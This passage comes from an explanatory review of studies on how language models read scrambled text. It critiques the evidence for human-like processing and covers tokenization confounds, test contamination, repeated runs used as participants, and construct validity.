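Types of damage that changed the hidden states less also tended to harm accuracy less. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, reordering sentences changed the states very little, and accuracy was between 72% and 74%. Reversing the letters of each word changed the states the most, and accuracy was 22%. This correlation doesn't show that one change causes the other, because severe damage could affect both the states and accuracy separately.

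The researchers also claimed that each model has its own consistent "cognitive pattern". Their main evidence is that Llama-3.1-8B's maps for SQuAD and BoolQ had a cosine similarity of 0.9994, where 1 is the maximum. But two lists of positive numbers that are all of similar size will always have a high cosine similarity, even if their patterns are unrelated.

Yu and colleagues calculated 11 embedding scores for damaged BoolQ passages, all between 0.863 and 0.993. These scores show how little the measure can reveal. The table compares the list of scores with three other lists. The correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them and runs from −1 to 1.

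| BoolQ figures compared with | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 1 | 1 |
| A list of 11 ones | 0.9993 | Undefined |
| The same figures in reverse order | 0.998 | −0.68 |

A list of ones, which has no pattern, is about as similar to the BoolQ figures as the two maps are to each other. Reversing the BoolQ figures gives a nearly opposite pattern that still scores 0.998. The layer maps may vary more than these 11 numbers, which would make a high score more meaningful. To find out, researchers could shuffle one map's entries many times and see what scores result.

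Even a meaningful similarity between the two maps would show only that one model is consistent. For the pattern to be unique, different models' maps must be less alike than maps from the same model. In their main text, Yu and colleagues say that the maps' colours vary between models, but they give no similarity score for any pair of models. If Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B also scored 0.999, the measure would provide no evidence of individual patterns. A fair test would match each BoolQ map to the SQuAD map it correlates with most and count how often both came from the same model.

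Yang and colleagues provide better support for a modest version of the claim. Each model's recovery scores followed similar curves on all four question sets, but the curves differed between models. Gemma-2-9B recovered most words early, while Llama-3.2-3B did so in two stages. The models differ consistently in how they process text, but three models are too few to show that every model has a unique pattern, and nothing about the curves justifies calling them "cognitive".

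### Locating a failure

Copying hidden states could show whether a wrong answer to a question with a scrambled word came from misreading the word or from a later mistake. The researcher would run the intact and scrambled versions of the question, then replace the hidden state at the scrambled word's last fragment with the one for the intact word. If the model then answers correctly, it probably failed to recover the word the first time, but if it still answers wrongly, the mistake more likely came later. Copying in the state for an unrelated word would show whether the replacement itself affects the answer.

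Hidden states can also contain information that is missing from a model's output. Kaplan and colleagues built nonwords by mixing fragments of real words, then trained a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords using Llama 2-7B's hidden states. The classifier was up to 89% accurate using the hidden state at the last fragment, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was only 61% accurate using the second-to-last fragment, so telling the two apart depended mostly on the model having processed the whole string. When a model corrects a misspelling without reporting it, its hidden states may therefore still indicate that the string was not a word. To show that the model can use this information, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the model got worse at reporting errors.

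These methods require access to the model's internals, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Outside researchers therefore can't use these methods to explain the crossovers between those two models' restoration and mathematics scores. They would first have to find the same crossovers in an open model.

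## Does human-like behaviour show a human-like process?

Researchers who can't inspect a model's internals often reason from a likeness between its behaviour and people's:

1. People show a certain pattern of behaviour because of a certain process.
2. A model shows the same pattern.
3. Therefore the model has the same process.

Human-like behaviour doesn't show a human-like process, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a short program could keep the first and last letters of each word, put the letters between them in alphabetical order, and look up the result in a word list prepared in the same way. It would recognise "porbelm" as "problem", because both become "pbelorm", but it wouldn't recognise "rpoblem" or "problme", because their outer letters have moved. According to the Cambridge email, human readers show the same pattern of success and failure.

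An experiment on invented names has a similar problem. When people continue a sentence that begins "After Corla went to bed", they tend to write "she", but they tend to write "he" if the name is "Corlak". The usual explanation is that people infer gender from the sound of the name, since "Corla" ends in a vowel and "Corlak" in a consonant. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a paper about software for running experiments on language models, reports the same tendency in GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B and Vicuna-1.5 13B, and describes it as inferring gender from the names' sound. But the models received only text, and in the paper's printed examples the final letter predicts the pronoun as well as the final sound does, so the models could be using spelling. A name like "Corlake" would separate the two explanations because it ends in a consonant sound but a vowel letter.

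How much a likeness counts as evidence depends on how often it would occur without the process:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the pattern with the process ÷ chance of the pattern without it)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some human process. If a human-like pattern of behaviour would appear in 90% of models with the process and 60% of models without it, finding the pattern raises the probability only to 27%. If it would appear in just 5% of models without the process, the probability rises to 82%. A similarity is therefore strong evidence only once the researcher has good reasons to reject the other causes. Yu and colleagues claimed two similarities between models and human readers of scrambled text, one in the difficulty of reading it and one in which letters matter most.

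### Extra tokens and longer fixations

Yu and colleagues found that scrambling increased the number of tokens in GPT-3.5-turbo's prompts by 46.5%. They compare this increase to the way people's eyes rest longer on jumbled words.

Shuffled text produces more tokens because the tokenizer cuts unfamiliar strings such as "doctro" into more pieces, before the model computes anything. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-27B share a tokenizer, so the same shuffled sentence is split into the same number of tokens for both. Yet the larger model was far better at restoring fully shuffled text, so the token count can't be a measure of how hard the text was for each model.

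Text can also use many tokens without being hard. Qwen3-30B lost little accuracy in mathematics when the tokenizer split every correctly spelled word into single letters. With a model that reads byte by byte, a word can become unreadable without using more tokens, because shuffling the letters of an English word doesn't change the number of bytes.

The comparison is partly valid, because a language model passes every token through all its layers, so a longer prompt requires more computation, time and money. But a human reader pauses on a jumbled word because it is hard to identify, and the token count doesn't depend on that difficulty. A better comparison would match the number of tokens in the damaged and clean texts, as Tsuji and colleagues did when they looked for "typo neurons". The researcher could then measure something that can vary with difficulty, such as how many layers a model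 needs to rebuild a word, or how much a reasoning model writes before it answers.

Wei and colleagues also found that the last fragment of a heavily scrambled word directs extra attention to the word's other fragments, which they say suggests that such words need more computational resources. However, the weights in each attention head always add up to one, so more attention to one part of the text means less to the rest, and the amount of computation stays the same. Heavier scrambling may also split a word into more fragments, which would increase the word's share of attention even if the model treated each fragment as before.

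### Which letters matter most

Swapping the first letters of words usually lowered the models' scores more than swapping the last letters, as it slows human readers more. This comparison is reasonably fair because both conditions move two letters. But at least three causes other than a human-like reading process could explain the result:

- English endings often carry little information. Many words end in "-ing", "-ed" or "-s", so almost any system that identifies words will lose more when the beginning changes.
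- A swap at the beginning can change how the tokenizer splits the whole word, while a swap at the end may leave the first piece intact.
- If typists make fewer mistakes at the beginnings of words, models will have seen fewer examples of such errors in training.

The first cause would affect people too, so the similarity could come from English rather than from anything people and models share. To test this, researchers could choose words whose last letters identify them as well as their first letters do, and check whether swaps at the beginning still do more harm than swaps at the end.

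Changes to a word's inner letters slow people the least, but in Yu and colleagues' completion tests they gave models the lowest of the three scores in 22 of 24 combinations of model and question set. People and models therefore seem to differ, but the two studies changed the inner letters differently. Rayner and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters whether the change was at the beginning, middle or end of the word. Yu and colleagues swapped two letters at the beginning or end, but shuffled all the inner ones.

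A random shuffle leaves one letter in its original place on average, whatever the length of the word. Shuffling the five inner letters of "problem" therefore moves about four of them, and shuffling the ten inner letters of a twelve-letter word moves about nine. The models may have done worst in this condition because it did the most damage. Testing them on Rayner and colleagues' 80 sentences, with the same swaps, would be a much better comparison.

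Letter shape would be even more useful, because it should affect people for a reason that doesn't apply to most language models. In the 1975 experiment on replaced letters, similar-looking replacements slowed readers less than others did. When inner letters were replaced ("pncblem"), reading took twice as long with similar-looking letters and three times as long with others. For initial letters ("qroblem"), it took 2.5 and four times as long. A model that receives token numbers doesn't receive the letters' shapes. If it also did better with similar-looking letters, and the tokenizer had split both versions into the same number of pieces, researchers would have to look for another cause. One possible cause is training text that scanning software had misread, from which the model could have learned that "c" and "o" often replace each other.

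### Human results without human participants

Some comparisons between people and models don't document the human data. Yu and colleagues' opening figure compares people, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4 on BoolQ, with original and scrambled text. But the paper describes no human participants and gives no source for the human result, so readers can't tell who took the test or whether they saw the same questions as the models.

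Yu and colleagues also argue from a difference in behaviour that models are unlike people. GPT-4 scored between 0.2% and 2.2% higher on some kinds of scrambled text than on the original, and they conclude that models' human-like abilities are "fundamentally statistical and data-driven". But the improvements are small, and the researchers tested more than 20 kinds of scrambled text, so a few slightly higher scores could easily have occurred by chance.

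The conclusion would be doubtful even if the improvements were real, because a process can be both statistical and human. Norris and Kinoshita propose that a person reading a jumbled word combines uncertain evidence about the letters with knowledge of which words are likely. Evidence that a model does something similar would suggest that its process is more like a human reader's.

Wei and colleagues claim that people, unlike models, turn to context when a word's form is too damaged. This claim has a similar weakness, because they tested only the models and took their account of people from earlier literature. They credit a 2006 paper by Rayner and colleagues with the claim that regions such as the prefrontal cortex infer heavily scrambled words from context. If they mean the study of jumbled words, Rayner and colleagues recorded eye movements, not brain activity, and argued that readers can't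 rely exclusively on context.

Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, warns that researchers often assume people would do well on a test without checking. She recommends giving people the exact items and wording if nobody has done so. The same applies when researchers assume people would do badly. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* describes text with nearly every word shuffled as almost unreadable to humans, and Cao and colleagues call fully shuffled text a significant challenge even for humans. Both descriptions are plausible, but researchers need scores from people who read the same sentences to measure how much people and models differ.

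### Questions the model has seen before

Ivanova's main example of a misleading test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012 as a test of everyday knowledge. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the test-taker has to work out what is too small. The answer is the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes it the trophy. By 2020, language models were scoring over 90%.

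The original set had fewer than 300 items, all now freely available online, so a model may have learned the answers in training. New items of this kind can also have shortcuts. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus "because it was going so fast", a model can work out that "it" is the racecar just from the association between "racecar" and "fast". More than 10% of the original items could be solved this way.

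Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by removing the first half of each sentence. Without it, a model has no information about what failed to fit into what, so it should do no better than chance at choosing between "trophy" and "suitcase". The models still scored above chance. This control works the same way as Cao and colleagues' passages of random letters.

Ivanova recommends writing new items rather than making small changes to famous ones. Replacing "trophy" with "prize" may not help because the words are closely associated. Scrambling the letters of a famous question has the same limitation, since a model may still associate it with the original. Producing new items in large numbers brings other problems. WinoGrande, a large set written by crowd workers, contains spelling mistakes and questions that rely on the assumption that someone good at mathematics is likely to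 be a professor. If an AI model writes the items, they may resemble its training data and be unusually easy for it.

Checking what a model has already seen is also difficult. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the papers that the experiments came from. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time on average and open-weight models 0.11%. A correct title is good evidence that the model encountered the paper, but a model that gets the title wrong could still have learned the study's materials or results. Searching the training data would be more reliable, but developers of closed models rarely make this possible. Ivanova therefore suggests that basic research should prioritise open models, while studies of practical performance or safety can use both kinds.

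### Wording and procedure

De Langis and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can change which of two models scores higher. Ivanova suggests that a prompt's style might matter because models can use dialect, vocabulary, capitalisation and punctuation as cues for imitating particular kinds of internet users.

Low scores on damaged text may have another explanation. If badly spelled questions tend to receive worse answers online, a model might give a worse answer even after recovering every word. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on irrelevant sentences provides some evidence against this. Damaging the irrelevant part of a problem should also have made the writer look careless, but it had little or no effect on accuracy. The effect might still be larger in other models or in open-ended tasks, where the quality of an answer can vary more.

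Procedures also vary between studies. Some researchers put the instructions in the system prompt, a standing message that comes before the conversation, while others put them in the question. Some ask all their questions in one conversation, and others start a new one for each question. Duan and colleagues say that researchers often leave out important details when they report their methods.

The choice between a single conversation and a new one for each sentence is especially important with scrambled text. In a single conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so by the eleventh sentence it has ten of its own attempts to use as examples. Worked examples considerably improved several models' restoration, and a model's own attempts might also help, or mislead it if they are wrong. A researcher who wants to measure performance without practice should start a new conversation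 for each sentence. One who wants to copy a human experiment, in which a participant reads many sentences in a row, may prefer a single conversation but should vary the order of the sentences.

### Whether repeated runs are participants

Duan and colleagues' software treats one conversation much like one participant. This is convenient for organising an experiment but misleading if the researcher analyses 100 conversations with GPT-4 as if they were 100 people. Repeated runs of one model on the same prompt differ only through randomness in how it produces its answers, whereas people differ in vocabulary, eyesight and reading experience.

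Researchers can adjust this randomness with a setting called temperature. Yu and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely next token and repeated runs produce nearly identical replies. Wu and colleagues found that answers varied very little over ten runs even with the models' default settings. To compare the spread of opinion, they asked each model to estimate how often each answer would occur. On text experiments, the best model's distributions differed from people's by 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match. Groups of people differed from each other by 0.05.

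A standard formula shows how little repeated runs can add:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of answers and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same source. If *r* is 0, 100 answers count as 100 independent answers. If *r* is 0.9, they count as about 1.1, and a researcher who treats them as independent will report a margin of error less than a ninth of the correct size.

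The right sample depends on the claim. Repeated runs show how consistently one model answers one prompt. A claim about that model's reading ability requires testing many different sentences, and a claim about language models in general requires testing many different models. Yu and colleagues tested eight models from only three families. Models in the same family share much of their design and probably much of their training data, so these eight provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would.

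### Human standards

Before psychologists use a test on a new group of people, they check that it measures the same thing in that group as in the original one, which is called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers can't assume measurement invariance when the new group consists of language models.

Reading tests that work for people can also fail for a language model, because two abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in the model. A person who can answer questions about a scrambled passage can normally also write out much of it, so performance on one task roughly predicts performance on the other. Flan-T5-xxl, however, answered most questions about scrambled passages without restoring the text.

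It also matters which people models are compared with. Ivanova notes that psychology relies too much on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are also overrepresented in models' training data. Rayner and colleagues' reading speeds come from students at one university and may not apply to children, people reading a second language, or languages with other writing systems.

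Comparisons can be unfair to models too. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers are quick to question a model's success but often accept its failure as evidence that it lacks an ability. One example is their discussion of sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which "are" has to agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man". Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. When Andrew Lampinen (2023) gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nested clauses than those in the human experiment.

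Ivanova advises using the same conditions for people and models unless there is a good reason not to. Millière and Rathkopf have a slightly different standard. They want the irrelevant demands of the task to be similar, which identical instructions don't guarantee. One disagreement concerns puzzles that change "ABC" to "ABE" and ask for the same change to "MNO". The answer is "MNQ", because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did much worse when the puzzle used an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. People can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting is less of an obstacle for them.

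Reversed words may create a similar inequality. A person can see all the letters of "rotcod" and read them from right to left. A model that receives the word as several tokens needs the spelling of each token before it can reverse the letters. It could fail because of this extra step even if it had detected that the words were backwards.

Experiments on jumbled text have also differed in whether they warned the reader. Warrington and colleagues told their volunteers that some letters might be mixed up, while Yu and colleagues' completion prompts didn't mention any damage. A fair comparison would warn both the volunteers and the models, or neither.

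A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it does first. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it answers. In one test, it had to work out what was too big in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars". After a few repetitions, the model favoured the wrong answer, the jars, but after more it favoured the glow sticks. The model and the problem hadn't changed, so the earlier wrong answer didn't show that the model was unable to solve it. Millière and Rathkopf compare this with a student who can't do a calculation mentally but succeeds with pen and paper.

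### When a different process still works

A model could also perform well by a process that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for concluding from this difference alone that the model lacks the ability. A model that has memorised thousands of sums can't add, because it will fail on new ones, but one that has learned a general method of addition can, even if no person would do it that way. On this view, ability depends on how well the method works on new cases.

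One objection is that human thought is the natural standard, because it is the only undisputed example of thought that uses language and because models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research should start from human abilities, but say that the definition of an ability shouldn't include the details of how people do it. Otherwise, a researcher could use the definition to settle a question that needs an experiment.

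Whether a model can read damaged words is therefore a separate question from whether it reads them as people do, though studies of scrambled text sometimes treat the two as one. The experiments on hidden states show that models combine information from a word's fragments over several layers, whereas people see the letters themselves. The processes clearly differ at the start, but that is no reason to deny that the model has recovered the word. The process does need to work on words, sentences and types of damage that the model hasn't seen before. The sorting program at the start of this section doesn't meet that requirement, because it fails when an outer letter moves.

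### Names that go beyond the evidence

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The Winograd challenge was known as a test of everyday knowledge, but models could pass much of it using word associations. Vid Kocijan and colleagues concluded that researchers should not "rely on a perceived connection between tasks and methods". A task may seem to require an ability only because people would use that ability to do it.

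In *Is Machine Psychology Here?* (2024), Lea Löhn and colleagues proposed seven requirements for giving human psychological tests to language models, compared 25 studies with them, and found a lack of suitable methods for checking reliability and construct validity. Ordinary benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found problems with definitions, tasks and scoring that undermined the claims based on the results.

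A psychological name can suggest findings that nobody has made. When a person scores high on a self-control questionnaire, psychologists have some basis for expecting certain behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of themselves do not match their behaviour, so calling a model's score "self-control" would suggest a prediction that may be false. Another example is "cognitive pattern", Yu and colleagues' name for a similarity between averaged hidden states.

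One remedy is to name a result after what the researchers measured. "Restored 94% of shuffled words" is more informative than "shows human-like perception" and easier to disprove. A broader name needs support from several different tests. Ivanova gives the example of a model that does well on 20 logical reasoning tasks with varied content and formats. It could have found a loophole in one task, but it is unlikely to have found a separate one in each of the 20.

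### Recommended practice

Ivanova makes 14 recommendations for designing and interpreting these studies. The table applies each of them to an experiment with scrambled text.

| Recommendation | In a scrambled-text experiment |
|---|---|
| Find out what the model may have learned about the test | Ask whether its training included spelling correction as well as the questions |
| Consider other strategies | List the answers that intact short words and digits would give away |
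| Include control conditions | Add passages of random letters, and clean text split into as many tokens as the damaged text |
| Avoid well-known items | Leave out the Cambridge email |
| Check items from crowd workers or programs | Look for jumbles with more than one solution |
| Test people and models under similar conditions | Give both the same warning and the same practice |
| Examine cultural features of the prompt | Repeat the test in other dialects and languages |
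| Compare with people | Give volunteers the same damaged sentences |
| Report the settings | Publish the damaged texts, prompts, model version and date |
| Don't rely too much on a model's scoring | Have people check a sample of the restorations |
| Don't treat a model's responses as universal human behaviour | State which readers the comparison is with |
| Don't assume that models use human methods | Compare the particular words that people and models get wrong |
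| Use more than one test | Combine detection, restoration and comprehension |
| Don't jump to conclusions | Limit claims to the models and kinds of damage tested |

None of the 14 deals directly with repeated runs, so researchers should also say what they counted as an independent observation.

Comparing errors is probably the most neglected of these in research on scrambled text. Suppose that people and a model both restore 90% of a set of words. If they mostly fail on the same words, even after the researcher accounts for length and rarity, a common process becomes more plausible. If the model fails on words that the tokenizer splits awkwardly and people fail on words that look like other words, their errors have different causes despite the equal scores.

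### What behaviour can show without a process

Supporters of machine psychology can reply that much of their work makes no claim about human-like processes. Hagendorff and colleagues want to discover patterns in models' behaviour that ordinary benchmarks miss. Duan and colleagues likewise argue that treating models as black boxes gives insight into their abilities and limits.

For describing and comparing models, behavioural results are useful even when the process behind them is unknown. A developer who learns that one model loses twice as much accuracy as another on misspelled questions can choose between them without knowing why. Wu and colleagues found that larger open-weight models matched people's average answers on text experiments more closely, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and fit. After they accounted for size, newer models were not significantly closer to people on text.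 Someone looking for an open-weight model that answers as people do can therefore start with the larger ones.

But avoiding claims about process doesn't remove the other problems. If the model memorised the questions, or if another wording reverses the result, the regularity won't hold for new users. The reply also weakens as predictions move further from the conditions researchers tested. Wu and colleagues found that one model's answers could match people's almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic. The match could vary greatly even between experiments from a single paper. They conclude that an experiment's design would predict the match better than a broad topic such as moral judgment or causal reasoning. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's success in one study of blame to predict its results in another.

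Predicting what happens under new conditions usually requires some idea of the cause. If letter swaps at the beginning of words do more harm because of how the tokenizer splits them, a model with a different tokenizer may not have the same weakness. If they do more harm because beginnings carry more information, changing the tokenizer won't remove the weakness, but the pattern may reverse in a language whose word endings carry more. Both explanations fit the existing scores, but they would lead a developer to make different changes.

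Behavioural results can suggest which causes to investigate. *The Personality Illusion* recommends combining behavioural experiments with studies of models' internals, and the research on word recovery shows how this can work. Yang and colleagues removed the words that models had rebuilt and found evidence that the models use them, without assuming that people read in the same way.
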